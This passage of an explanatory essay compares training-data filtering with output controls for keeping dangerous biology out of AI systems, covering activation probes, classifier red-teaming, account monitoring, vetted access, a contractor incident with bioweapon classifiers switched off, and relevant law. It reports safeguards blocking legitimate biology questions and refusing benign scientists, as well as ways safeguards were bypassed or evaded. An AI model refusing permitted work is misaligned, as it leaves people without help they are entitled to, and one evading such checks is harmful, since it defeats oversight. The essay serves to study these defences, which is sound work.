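When a company runs the model on its own servers, its software decides whether to include a module before the model reads the prompt, so a jailbreak can't switch a missing module back on. A publisher of open weights can delete the module before release, and people who download the model then get something close to a filtered one. Maiwald and colleagues count the ability to produce versions with and without the module as an advantage over filtering. But the full model has to exist somewhere, and a thief who copies its weights gets the virology module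 too, which is a risk that filtering avoids.

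## Does a model need to know about a harm in order to refuse?

A model that has learned no dangerous virology can't explain how H5N1 came to spread through the air, but it may also fail to recognize that it should decline a question about this. Similarly, a new clerk at a chemical supplier who has never heard of nerve agents might fill a worrying order that an experienced colleague would question. By this reasoning, a developer should teach a model about a harm and then teach it how to respond, and filtering the training data could make the model less safe. Rathi and Radford find this worry intuitive and trace it to a 2021 essay by J. Wu on training antiracist machines.

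### Experiments with toxic text

Much of the evidence for the objection concerns toxic text, such as insults, threats and obscenity. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) used an automated classifier to remove different amounts of toxic text from a web dataset, then trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on what was left. The models trained on the most heavily filtered data wrote the least toxic text, but they were the worst at identifying it, even after further training on that task. The models that were best at identifying it were trained on data filtered the opposite way, with the least toxic documents removed.

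Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that introduced RMU, tested whether toxic training data could make the finished model less toxic in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text, plus varying amounts from 4chan, an anonymous forum they treated as almost completely toxic.

They had a theory about why this might work. A model represents a concept roughly as a direction in its activations, and it has more concepts than it has room for, so some directions overlap. Li and colleagues measure this overlap as follows:

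entanglement of concept *i* = the largest value of |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ| over every other concept *j*

Here each *v* is a concept's direction, scaled to length 1. An entanglement of 0 means the concept's direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 means it lies along the same line as another concept's. In a toy model with 12 concepts and only four dimensions, a rare concept became less entangled as the researchers added examples of it. If toxicity is rare in a model's training data, its direction may overlap with those of harmless concepts, in which case pushing the model away from toxicity will damage its other abilities.

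The main test used steering, which shifts the model's activations away from the toxic direction as it writes. The researchers scored the toxicity of the model's text from 0 to 100 and measured its loss on ordinary web text, where a higher loss means worse predictions.

| Steering | Toxicity, clean data | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean data | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
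| Weak | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium | 28.3 | 8.2 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained partly on 4chan was more toxic than the clean model. With weak steering, it was less toxic than the clean model under strong steering, and it predicted ordinary text better. The benefit shrank when 4chan made up more than 10% of the training data.

Other methods of control gave mixed results. Training the models to prefer better answers over worse ones reduced toxicity to 27 with the 4chan data and 39 without it, but training them on good examples left them almost equal, at 38 and 39. Li and colleagues also ran an automated jailbreak on 200 harmful requests. Under strong steering, it succeeded 46% of the time against the model trained without 4chan data and 38.5% of the time against the model trained with it. This difference of 15 requests could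 easily be partly due to chance.

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, studied refusals more directly. They scored web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5, pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different selections, and then trained the models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. At that point even a model pretrained on raw web text refused almost every harmful request. The researchers then trained the models on school maths problems, which have nothing to do with safety, and many of the refusals disappeared. Afterwards, the models complied with these shares of harmful requests:

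- 38.8% after pretraining on the raw web text
- 43.8% after pretraining only on text that scored 0
- 33.6% when the researchers added milder harmful text, rewritten to explain its risks
- 25.1% when they also added dialogues in which someone refuses a harmful request
- 20.0% when they also added articles on why such requests are wrong

Marking harmful passages with a special tag during pretraining cut the figure further, to about 8%.

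Maini and colleagues conclude that the model trained only on safe text did worse than the raw-text model because it had never seen unsafe patterns and so had not learned to respond to them. This is plausible, but keeping only the safest text also removes a lot of ordinary information, which could have weakened the model in other ways. The later improvements were also much larger than the five points lost through filtering, and the researchers achieved most of them with rewritten material instead of the harmful originals. A model may therefore need to learn something about a harmful subject, but it could do so without the documents a developer most wants to remove.

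### Refusing what is unfamiliar

Rathi and Radford tested the objection on medical knowledge. They taught their largest models, including the ones they had trained on data with medicine filtered out, to refuse common health questions while answering ordinary requests as usual. Then they tested the models on new questions of both kinds.

The model trained with the stricter form of token filtering, which replaces medical words with a placeholder, refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model. It did not refuse ordinary requests notably more often. The model trained with the milder form, which lets a model read medical words but not learn to predict them, refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered one. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions, which would make it useless as an assistant. It did somewhat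 better when the researchers trained it to give a single refusal marker instead of a sentence.

If the strictly filtered model refused twice as often, the unfiltered model refused at most half of the health questions. The unfiltered model knew far more medicine and had the same refusal training, so knowing a subject is not enough to make a model refuse questions about it.

Rathi and Radford suggest that the filtered model only has to separate familiar material from unfamiliar material. A word like "catheter" hardly ever appeared in its training data, so a question containing it stands out. Toxic text lacks such a clue, because a cruel remark can consist entirely of everyday words. The result for the milder filter fits this explanation, since that model's training data included the medical words. The failure of document filtering is harder to explain, because it also removes most medical text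 from the training data.

A model that relies on unfamiliarity to decide what to refuse will struggle to make finer distinctions. In a separate test on much smaller models, Rathi and Radford trained simple classifiers on the models' activations to tell neurology papers from infectious disease papers. The classifiers did substantially worse with token-filtered models than with unfiltered ones, though they could still separate medical text from everything else. A model trained without virology could probably learn to refuse the whole subject. It would be much harder to teach it to help a vet monitor poultry for H5N1 but refuse someone who wants to make the virus spread.

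Rathi and Radford reply that a filtered model only needs to refuse questions it has no answer to. A missed refusal also does less harm when the model lacks the relevant knowledge. When asked how adults usually get botulism, their document-filtered model named *Salmonella*, *E. coli* and *Listeria*, which cause other illnesses. An attacker would gain nothing from an answer like that, but it could mislead an ordinary user, so developers still have a reason to want the model to refuse.

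### Knowledge and dispositions

O'Brien and colleagues propose a distinction between dispositions and knowledge that could reconcile these results. A disposition, which they call a propensity, is a tendency to behave in a certain way, such as writing insults or trying to comply with harmful requests. A model can have one without knowing anything precise. Knowledge such as the list of H5N1 mutations is precise and comes from a small share of the training documents. They speculate that a model may need to understand a bad disposition in order to resist it, but that this isn't true of knowledge, which developers can simply filter out.

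The distinction helps explain why filtering looks harmful in one experiment and useful in another. Maini and colleagues counted a failure whenever a model tried to help with a harmful request, while O'Brien and colleagues measured whether a model knew the answers. A model that tries to help but gives useless instructions would fail the first test and pass the second.

Other results also suggest that filtering is a weak way to control dispositions. O'Brien and colleagues found that the filtered models from *Safety Pretraining* did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that image generators trained on no pictures labelled unsafe still produced some unsafe ones, apparently by combining elements of safe pictures. Later fine-tuning on safe pictures alone made unsafe outputs more common. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes improving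 models' dispositions by adding synthetic text to the pretraining data, which does not obviously require filtering the rest.

Rathi and Radford's experiment fits the distinction between knowledge and dispositions less neatly. Filtering out medical documents targets knowledge, but it left a model that refused the wrong things. Filtering out a subject may therefore affect a model's dispositions too, so developers should test its refusals as well as its knowledge.

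### Persuasion, fraud and hacking

Many kinds of misuse involve both knowledge and dispositions. For each, the hypothesis suggests asking whether the harm requires precise knowledge and whether that knowledge comes from only a few documents.

For persuasion, the answer to both is mostly no. A model can learn to persuade from advertisements, sermons, novels, court judgments and arguments on internet forums. Rathi and Radford want models that help people write good prose but do not help run disinformation campaigns. The prose may be equally good in both cases, so a filter that removed the skill would make the model much less useful to honest writers.

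Fraud is a more mixed case. Any model that can write a polite letter can write a fake one from a bank, unless it refuses. A filter might remove the details that other schemes depend on, such as a weakness in how one payment company checks identities. But many documents about fraud are warnings from banks and the police. A model trained without them might not recognize a scam when a user asks whether a message is genuine, much as the models in Longpre and colleagues' study got worse at spotting toxic text. Maini and colleagues kept the subject in their training data by rewriting harmful web pages as dialogues in which an assistant refuses to help with fraud, deception or hacking and explains why.

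In hacking, the details of a flaw in one particular program are precise knowledge that may appear in only a few documents. Finding a new flaw is a skill that draws on ordinary programming, and a model can also get better at it by practicing during reinforcement learning.

A skill like this is neither a precise fact nor a disposition, so we can infer little from the hypothesis about whether filtering would work on it. Biology also has skills of this kind, such as working out why an experiment failed.

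### A filter has to know what it blocks

If the model can't recognize what it should refuse, another part of the system may have to. The same problem arises with copyright. Bogen and colleagues point out that an output filter can block pictures of Spider-Man only if it can identify him, which it has probably learned to do from pictures of him. A company could remove every trace of Spider-Man from its image model and still have a filter that has learned what he looks like.

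Exact copies are easier to block. A company can compare digital fingerprints of images without keeping the images themselves, but a new drawing of Spider-Man won't match the fingerprint of an old one. Bogen and colleagues see the same tension in privacy and safety. Their example is Facebook, which once asked people to upload intimate images of themselves so it could find and remove copies.

Filters on training data also depend on knowledge of what they remove. O'Brien and colleagues needed documents on the hazardous subject to build their blocklist. Rathi and Radford built their classifier on a small language model and tried taking half of that model's pretraining text from medical papers to make the classifier better at recognizing medical text. A developer may therefore have to train one model on a subject in order to filter that subject out of another model's training data.

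The documents used to build a filter for real weapons knowledge would be dangerous, because they would save an attacker the trouble of searching. O'Brien and colleagues worked with fairly harmless material and still decided not to publish the documents their filter had removed. Developers of the most capable models may also have trouble getting good labels. Rathi and Radford used labels from models far more capable than the ones they were training, and they expect such a gap in capability to become harder to find as models grow.

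But the part of the system that recognizes a dangerous request can be separate from the part that answers it. A sniffer dog can find explosives without being able to make a bomb, and users can't get an explanation of virology from a classifier that returns only a score. A company that hosts its own model can train it on filtered data and use a more knowledgeable classifier to check the questions, which answers much of the original objection.

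Users of an open-weight model can run it without the classifier, but if the filtering has worked, the model still won't have learned the H5N1 findings. Steering is a riskier way to control a disposition, because a user who switched it off in Li and colleagues' experiment would have a more toxic model than if it had been trained without 4chan data.

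## Controls on outputs and on who may ask

A company that hosts its own model can judge each request as it arrives, instead of deciding whether to train the model on the H5N1 paper months before anyone asks about it.

In October 2024 Anthropic published a plan for doing this, available on the web page for its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The plan supplemented the model's own refusals with access controls, classifiers that act during a conversation, slower monitoring afterwards and a rapid response to newly discovered jailbreaks.

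### Refusals and classifiers

A model trained to refuse can take the whole conversation into account, so it may distinguish a vet's question about how to test for an H5N1 mutation from a question about how to produce it. Refusal training also needs no extra software, but the model that decides whether to refuse is the same one the user is trying to persuade.

A classifier is a separate program, so a prompt that gets around the model's restrictions doesn't automatically get past the classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers*, which Anthropic published in January 2025, describes a pair of classifiers, one that checks the user's prompt and one that checks the answer as the model writes it. Engineers start from a "constitution", a document stating what the model may and may not help with, and use it to generate artificial training examples. When the policy changes, they can edit the constitution,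 generate new examples and retrain the classifiers.

That first system increased the computation needed to run the model by 23% and refused 0.38% of ordinary requests, according to Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), whose paper *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes the system's successor. The main weakness they found in the old design was that it judged questions and answers separately, and an answer can look harmless without the question. They replaced the two classifiers with one that reads each part of the answer together with the conversation so far. It was harder to bypass but needed 50% more computation.

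To reduce computation, a small classifier screened everything and a larger one checked only what the small one flagged. Many false alarms from the small classifier were acceptable because its flags led to a second check instead of a refusal.

### Reading the model's activations

The newest layer reads the activations that the model computes anyway while it writes. A probe is a very simple classifier that turns those numbers into a score for each token:

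score = *w* · *a* + *k*

Here *a* is the model's activations from all its layers, joined into one list, and *w* and *k* are numbers that the probe learns from labelled examples. A higher score means the exchange is more likely to be harmful.

One odd token can produce a high score by accident, so Cunningham and colleagues averaged the scores over 16 tokens during training. Their labels also covered whole exchanges, and a harmful conversation may begin with several harmless sentences. A probe trained in the usual way would learn to score those sentences as partly harmful, so the researchers based the training mostly on the tokens that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful.

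Probes use very little compute. In the paper's example, a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate four-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion, more than 20,000 times as many.

In the finished system, a probe reads every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. The system then combines the two results:

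final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The combination works better than either part because the two tend to make different mistakes. Anthropic tried the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. The probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, which cleared more than 99% of what it received, so the whole system flagged 0.05% of all traffic.

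Cunningham and colleagues also paid people to attack each version. The attackers looked for a single method that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's to more than five of the questions.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Ordinary requests refused | Computing cost (old design = 100) |
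|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old design, rebuilt | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Question and answer read together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then large | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The clearest gain is in the cost of running a model. If the old design added 23%, the new one would add less than 1%. Refusals fell from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the probe accounts for less of that drop than the figures suggest, because the team's rebuilt version of the old design already refused only 0.073%. The final system refused slightly more than the two versions before it.

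The evidence on robustness is encouraging but thin. At the old design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have found three to four vulnerabilities on average. If the attempts were independent, that rate would produce one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The team also changed the questions and payments partway through. In an estimated 1,736 hours of attempts, no attacker got the final system to give all eight answers at the required level of detail.

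These rates differ from the failure rate *f* in the earlier invented example, which was the share of malicious questions that get a dangerous answer. An attacker who fails can try again, so a company needs to know how many attackers eventually succeed, which a rate per attempt doesn't measure. In a separate test on about 7,000 stored exchanges from earlier attacks, the attack success rate against a probe working alone was about 1.4%, but those attackers had not been trying to beat the probe. Determined users have sometimes got past controls of this kind, including an earlier version of this system.

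Biologists are also likely to be refused more often than an overall refusal rate of 0.05% suggests. Suppose ten of every million requests are malicious. The system refuses 500 of the million, so at least 490 refusals go to people who meant no harm. Few of those people will be asking for recipes or help with spreadsheets. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

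Google has added probes to the versions of Gemini that its customers use, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). But a probe for one danger doesn't automatically work for another. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes a probe that enforces one fixed policy on hacking for one model. Extending the method to biological weapons would take new training data, a clear policy and separate tests. Another language model produced the labels for the hacking probe, and a company that used such labels for virology would need the labeling model to understand virology.

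### Watching an account over time

A classifier that reads one conversation would not flag the laboratory agent's five ordinary orders with five suppliers, but monitoring can connect the orders. Because no user is waiting for the result, the company can use slower and more capable models than it could during a conversation and pass difficult cases to people.

Anthropic is moving towards storing 30 days of data from its most capable models, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's summary of the company's risk report. Anthropic's main reason is that a weapons project may consist of requests that look harmless one at a time. It has also caught several attackers using a customer's stolen account against that customer, and found some of them only by looking across many requests. The change is worse for customers who had arranged for Anthropic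 to store nothing, and the blogger expects some in heavily regulated industries to leave.

Monitoring usually finds a problem after the model has answered, which matters more when an attacker needs little help. Anthropic thinks a model could give meaningful help with a biological weapon only through repeated interactions over weeks, which would leave time to notice the pattern and close the account. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) doubts this in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the same document. An attacker may be stuck on a single step, and one conversation might be enough to get past it, in which case only a control that blocks the answer would work.

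### Vetted access

The remaining layer depends on who the user is. Under Anthropic's 2024 plan, a partner that wanted looser safeguards would have to show that it was trustworthy and that its work was beneficial.

By 2026 Anthropic was offering the same model under two names, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (ai.rud.is). Fable has broader blocking classifiers and is open to the public, while Mythos is available by invitation. Gradient routing and add-on modules are meant to produce a similar pair of products by changing the weights, whereas Anthropic changes only the software around them.

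Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives biology professionals access to several Claude models, including Mythos, with more permissive safeguards. In an announcement about support for scientists, the company said it was working with the US government on access to Mythos-class models for life-science research and had enrolled the first participants.

Credentials are easier to check than intentions, but requiring them can exclude honest people. Anthropic's subscription plan for scientists, which does not unlock the restricted biology, is open to heads of laboratories at academic or nonprofit institutions, who can then add their own researchers. If a company used the same rule to control access to dangerous biology, it would exclude capable scientists at start-ups. It would also rely on each laboratory head to know what everyone they added was doing.

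### Eleven months without the classifiers

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its biological-weapons classifiers had not been running on traffic from contractors who rate and test Claude's answers. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which draws on the company's risk report.

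The cause was a software flag meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have blocked, so nobody reviewing flagged conversations could have noticed that any were missing. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors. Anthropic admitted that many vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers it plans for, and that an attacker could probably have got a job testing the safeguards.

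Anthropic then had its Claude Sonnet 5 model check everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's staff had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Employees read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the deliberate tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few of the conversations were potentially dual-use.

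The company could do this only because it had kept the transcripts. It thinks the gap very probably did not raise real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short. But the average contractor had more than 2,600 exchanges, and a patient attacker could have spread a project over many short conversations. A review that scores each transcript separately could miss that, for the same reason a real-time classifier could.

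Only controls that have to be kept running can fail in this way. A data filter can miss documents, but once it has kept the H5N1 paper out of the weights, a wrong setting cannot put it back. A classifier protects only the traffic that engineers route through it, and every new product, contractor platform or internal tool is another route they have to remember. Anthropic did not consider the contractor platforms in its previous risk report, in February, and has since raised its estimate of the risk at that time from very low to low. A company could look for such gaps by sending a known test request down every route each day and checking that the classifier blocks it.

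Vetting failed on the same platforms. In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors had obtained a key that let them use models beyond their assigned work. For about two weeks those models included Mythos Preview, then one of the company's most capable, with no biological classifiers blocking its answers. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of finding out.

Mowshowitz concludes that someone who claims to have beaten the classifiers may well have bypassed them without a jailbreak. Anthropic wrote that the discovery made "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely. Tests like Cunningham and colleagues' can't measure this risk, because the classifier is always on in those tests.

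### Five cases of biological research

A month later Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on misuse it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It includes five cases of biological research that could have helped someone develop a weapon. McPhillips reported for CNN that these cases involved possible gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities, and that the subjects included bird flu and novel venoms and toxins. The users had got around regional blocks and disguised the purpose of their work.

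Anthropic banned accounts and strengthened its safeguards, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. Anthropic did not establish that anyone was building a weapon. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* reports that the company stressed that work on a new vaccine can look much like work on a weapon, and said it had erred on the side of caution in every case.

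The cases show that a company can learn much more from accounts than from documents. A filter could have found that a paper was about bird flu, but not that a user was hiding their location or the purpose of their research. The extra evidence still did not settle whether the research was legitimate. A scientist in a country that Anthropic doesn't serve has to hide their location to use Claude for anything, including vaccine research. Disguising the purpose of the research is more suspicious, but someone might also do that if Claude kept refusing their legitimate questions.

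There were other doubtful cases besides these five. In 30 days of activity, Anthropic found about 35 separate research efforts with potentially concerning features. The company may never learn the truth about most such projects, which makes this kind of judgment hard to improve. Engineers can test a classifier for weapons content against examples that experts have labelled, but nobody can reliably label intent if the company bans the user without finding out what the research was for.

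A wrongly banned scientist loses a useful tool and can appeal or go elsewhere, while a wrongly trusted one might cause a pandemic, so Anthropic had good reason to be cautious. But a company that resolves every doubtful case against the user loses the advantage that output controls were supposed to have over a filter, which is the ability to distinguish a vaccine researcher from an attacker.

### Why the weights have to stay secret

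Of these layers, only refusal training is in the weights, so a thief who copied Mythos 5 could run it without the classifier, the probe, the account records or the identity checks.

Anthropic's defences against theft include two-person approval for access to the weights and limits on how fast data can leave its network. It designed them to stop criminals, activist hackers and corporate spies. ai.rud.is reports that they do not cover sophisticated insiders or the most capable state attackers, and that Anthropic says no leading developer can currently stop such attackers. This gap matters because US intelligence agencies believe that several states probably have active biological or chemical weapons programmes. It may also become more dangerous as output controls improve, because stealing the weights becomes more attractive when other ways to use the model without safeguards get harder.

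A rival can also copy part of a model without stealing it, by collecting its answers in bulk and training another model on them. This unauthorized distillation could pass on dangerous abilities without the safeguards. Anthropic considers an attack successful if training on about 10,000 transcripts improves the copy on high-risk tasks. It now shortens and rewrites some of the reasoning that Fable 5 shows users. In its tests, this clearly reduced what a copy learned about coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed.

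Even perfect security protects only the company's own model. Other developers publish their models' weights, and the best open-weight models have generally trailed the best closed ones by a matter of months.

If dangerous biology followed the same pattern, a company's output controls would keep a new ability from attackers for a few months, until someone published an equally capable model without controls. The pattern may not hold, because a model can catch up in general ability without catching up in biology, and publishers of open weights can filter their training data, as Moonshot did with hacking. But a short lag makes those publishers' filtering choices more important, because a closed company's classifier can't block the outputs of a model that someone else has released.

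### How quickly a company can fix a mistake

Fable 5 shows what output controls can do that a data filter can't. When Anthropic launched the model, it blocked almost all biology questions, because its tests suggested the model could give an attacker help they could not find anywhere else. Blocked questions went to Opus 5, a less capable model, so users usually still got an answer. Anthropic knew the block would frustrate many people with harmless questions, but the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months.

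Anthropic then spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's constitution with advice from outside experts, and retrained the classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company's August 7 announcement, reports that the update cut the number of biology questions sent to the weaker model by about 85%. Users could now ask Fable about laboratory results, symptoms and schoolwork.

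Nobody had to change the weights for Fable to answer those questions in August. If Anthropic had filtered biology out of the training data as broadly as it first blocked it, the model would not have been able to answer them, and the company would have had to train the missing material back in. A company can close an account or change a threshold in a day, and Anthropic shut out the contractors in 90 minutes. Teaching a classifier to make finer distinctions took weeks, which is longer than the day that supporters of output controls sometimes say a correction takes, but still much faster than another pretraining run.

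Supporters' other claim, that legitimate science doesn't suffer, was only partly true of Fable in August. It still sent questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model, and Anthropic said it was not yet usable for professional biology or drug development. As an example of how such a policy can hinder research, the announcement describes captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A chemist doing similar work today would ask about toxins and, without vetted access, would get the weaker model's answer.

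Fable might help that chemist no more than a model trained on filtered data would. But the knowledge is in Fable's weights, so Anthropic could give the chemist access as soon as it had verified who they were.

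## What laws and company policies regulate today

In *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), Google applies the copyright distinction between inputs and outputs to most AI, but not to the most powerful models. It asks the US government to regulate widely used AI, such as chatbots, through rules that "address outputs, not inputs". Google describes training on public web pages as a "transformative, non-expressive use" and compares it to an art student walking through a gallery. Under this view, infringement would depend only on whether a particular picture or passage copies an existing work. Google does support one control on inputs, which would let website owners opt out of training with a machine-readable tag.

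Google proposes an industry-funded regulator, under federal oversight, to maintain standards for building, testing and deploying frontier (the most advanced) models. A standard for building a model could cover its training data, although Google doesn't mention filtering. Google therefore applies "outputs, not inputs" to copyright and everyday harms, but not to weapons.

Google suggests first defining frontier models as those that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, then switching to a test of whether a model can give expert-level help with weapons or serious cyberattacks. The protein models that Maiwald and colleagues studied took far less computing power to train. A regulator that kept the first definition would miss such models, even though filtering is sometimes the main safeguard for them.

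In *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, Gondwe (2026), who studies journalism, objects to the division between what a model learns and what it outputs. Gondwe argues that existing laws depend on identifying a specific act, a clearly injured person and a responsible institution, and that many harms from everyday AI don't fit. A chatbot can summarize a local newspaper's reporting and draw readers away without copying any one article. A freelance journalist can formally opt out just as a large media company can, but may never find out that a developer used the work.

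These are good objections to relying on outputs in copyright, and the newspaper's complaint is close to market dilution. They have little bearing on hazardous knowledge, which Google already treats separately. Gondwe also objects that companies would help fund and govern the new regulator, which would receive their audit reports in confidence, and this criticism does apply to hazardous knowledge. Gondwe wants a public-interest majority on the regulator's board and public summaries of the audits, with narrow exceptions for security risks and trade secrets. Without something like that, outsiders couldn't tell whether an auditor had looked at a company's filtering at all.

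### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them a way to show that they comply, and the European Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. The copyright chapter applies to all such developers, while the safety chapter covers only the most advanced models. Its drafters wrote in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* that they assumed 5 to 15 companies would be subject to it. Companies can sign the chapters separately. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

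| What the rule acts on | Copyright chapter | Safety chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Respect paywalls and opt-outs, and skip sites that authorities recognize as persistent infringers | Filtering is one possible safeguard |
| Weights | No specific measure | Protect them from theft until the company publishes or deletes them |
| Outputs | Prevent infringing copies of training material | Monitoring, refusals and vetted access are possible safeguards |
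| Procedures | Keep a copyright policy and handle complaints | Assess risks before release and report to the EU's AI Office |

The copyright chapter's data rules, as set out by the European Commission, concern how a developer got a work and whether its owner objected, not what the work contains. A developer could collect the H5N1 paper from an open website if its owner had not opted out, but could not collect the heron essay from behind a paywall.

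Earlier drafts of the Code's copyright chapter also tried to regulate the model itself. COMMUNIA's *Our thoughts on the final version of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) describes how a measure against outputs that resembled protected works became a measure against memorization, which the drafters then dropped. Their chair had pointed out that memorization is a technical term with no legal definition. Four months later, the Munich court held that memorized lyrics in OpenAI's models were infringing copies. Signing the Code would not have protected OpenAI from that ruling, because the chapter does not change copyright law.

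Some people opposed the drafts because they worried about free expression. De Cock (2025), in *From Upload to Output Filters*, argued that software can't recognize parody, and that there is little reason to block a chatbot's answer in advance because it goes to one person in private. (De Cock lobbies for technology companies and non-profits.) The point about privacy is reasonable for a song lyric, but it fails for weapons because a private answer may be all an attacker needs.

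The safety chapter lists eight example safeguards, starting with filtering training data. Its example of data to filter is data that might teach a model to give an unfaithful account of its own reasoning, rather than hazardous knowledge. The list is joined by "and/or", so a company can choose output controls alone.

Safeguards must also be robust enough against jailbreaks and fine-tuning, given how the company releases the model, and this condition may matter more than the list. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the company must not put the model on the market. A publisher of open weights would struggle to meet the robustness condition with refusal training, which users can remove cheaply. For a sufficiently dangerous open-weight model, the chapter could in effect require filtering the training data, even though no measure mentions such a duty.

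The Code has firm rules about training data for copyright, although the theory of non-expressive use implies that copyright rules should focus mainly on outputs. It leaves data filtering optional for weapons, where the case for filtering is stronger. This is probably because an opt-out is easy to write into a rule, whereas there is no agreed list of hazardous documents.

### Three state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, regulates developers' safety procedures. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, follow it, and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. To reduce those risks, a company could filter training data, use classifiers, or do both.

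New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 is similar but adds annual independent audits from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). None of the three laws prescribes a data filter or an output classifier. An audit against a company's own framework will cover filtering only if the company commits to it there.

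SB 53 contains one rule about the content of answers. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information a model outputs if the public can already get it in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. If a chatbot only repeated findings from the H5N1 paper, the developer could claim this exclusion because the findings are on the journal's website. The exclusion does not account for what Bostrom calls an attention hazard, which here is the danger of drawing attention to the paper. It would be harder to use if the model had combined scattered facts into a method that nobody had published.

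### Laws on dangerous information

US law treats one kind of scientific knowledge as secret no matter who discovers it. The Atomic Energy Act defines "restricted data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, and on producing nuclear material or using it to generate energy, unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call this information "born secret". The Act makes it a crime to disclose restricted data with intent to harm the United States or with reason to believe the data will be used to do so. It is also a crime to acquire the data with intent to harm the country.

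The government tested this power in *United States v. Progressive* (1979). *The Progressive*, a magazine, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had worked from public sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants. Judge Robert Warren doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it could help a medium-sized country build a bomb sooner. He blocked publication while the case continued. About six months later a newspaper printed a letter with much of the same information, and the government dropped the case. No appeals court decided whether the born-secret rule is constitutional.

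Morland had derived a dangerous fact from documents that didn't state it, and developers now worry that a model might do the same. On the government's reading of the Act, a model that worked out a warhead design from unclassified physics would have produced restricted data, even if its developer had filtered out every secret document.

US law has no equivalent for biology. In December 2011 a federal board with only advisory power asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave key details out of two papers on H5N1 strains that could spread through the air between ferrets. The board changed its recommendation after the researchers revised the papers, and the journals published both in 2012.

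Under US criminal law, whether it is illegal to give someone dangerous instructions depends, for most such instructions, on the speaker's state of mind. A federal statute forbids teaching someone to make a weapon of mass destruction if the teacher intends the lesson to be used for a violent federal crime, or knows that the student plans to use it for one. A company whose chatbot answers millions of strangers will rarely know that a user has such a plan.

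Eugene Volokh, a law professor, asked in *Crime-Facilitating Speech* (2005) when the First Amendment should protect information that helps criminals. Volokh would generally protect it, because most such information also has lawful uses, but proposed three exceptions:

- The speaker tells a few people, knowing that they are likely to use the information for a crime.
- The information has almost no lawful value.
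- The information could cause extraordinary harm, on the scale of a nuclear attack or a plague, even if it also has lawful uses.

The third exception fits the most dangerous information a model might reveal about H5N1, and it doesn't depend on what the company knew about the user. But it is a scholar's proposal that the Supreme Court has not adopted.

### Whether a model's answers are speech

Peter Salib, also a law professor, argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that a chatbot's answers are nobody's speech. The model has no constitutional rights. The developer built a system that can produce almost any sentence and did not intend to communicate the one it produced. The user only asked the question. Salib accepts that people have an interest in receiving information, but thinks that interest deserves weaker protection than speech does. On his view, a government could require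 output controls without meeting the strictest constitutional test.

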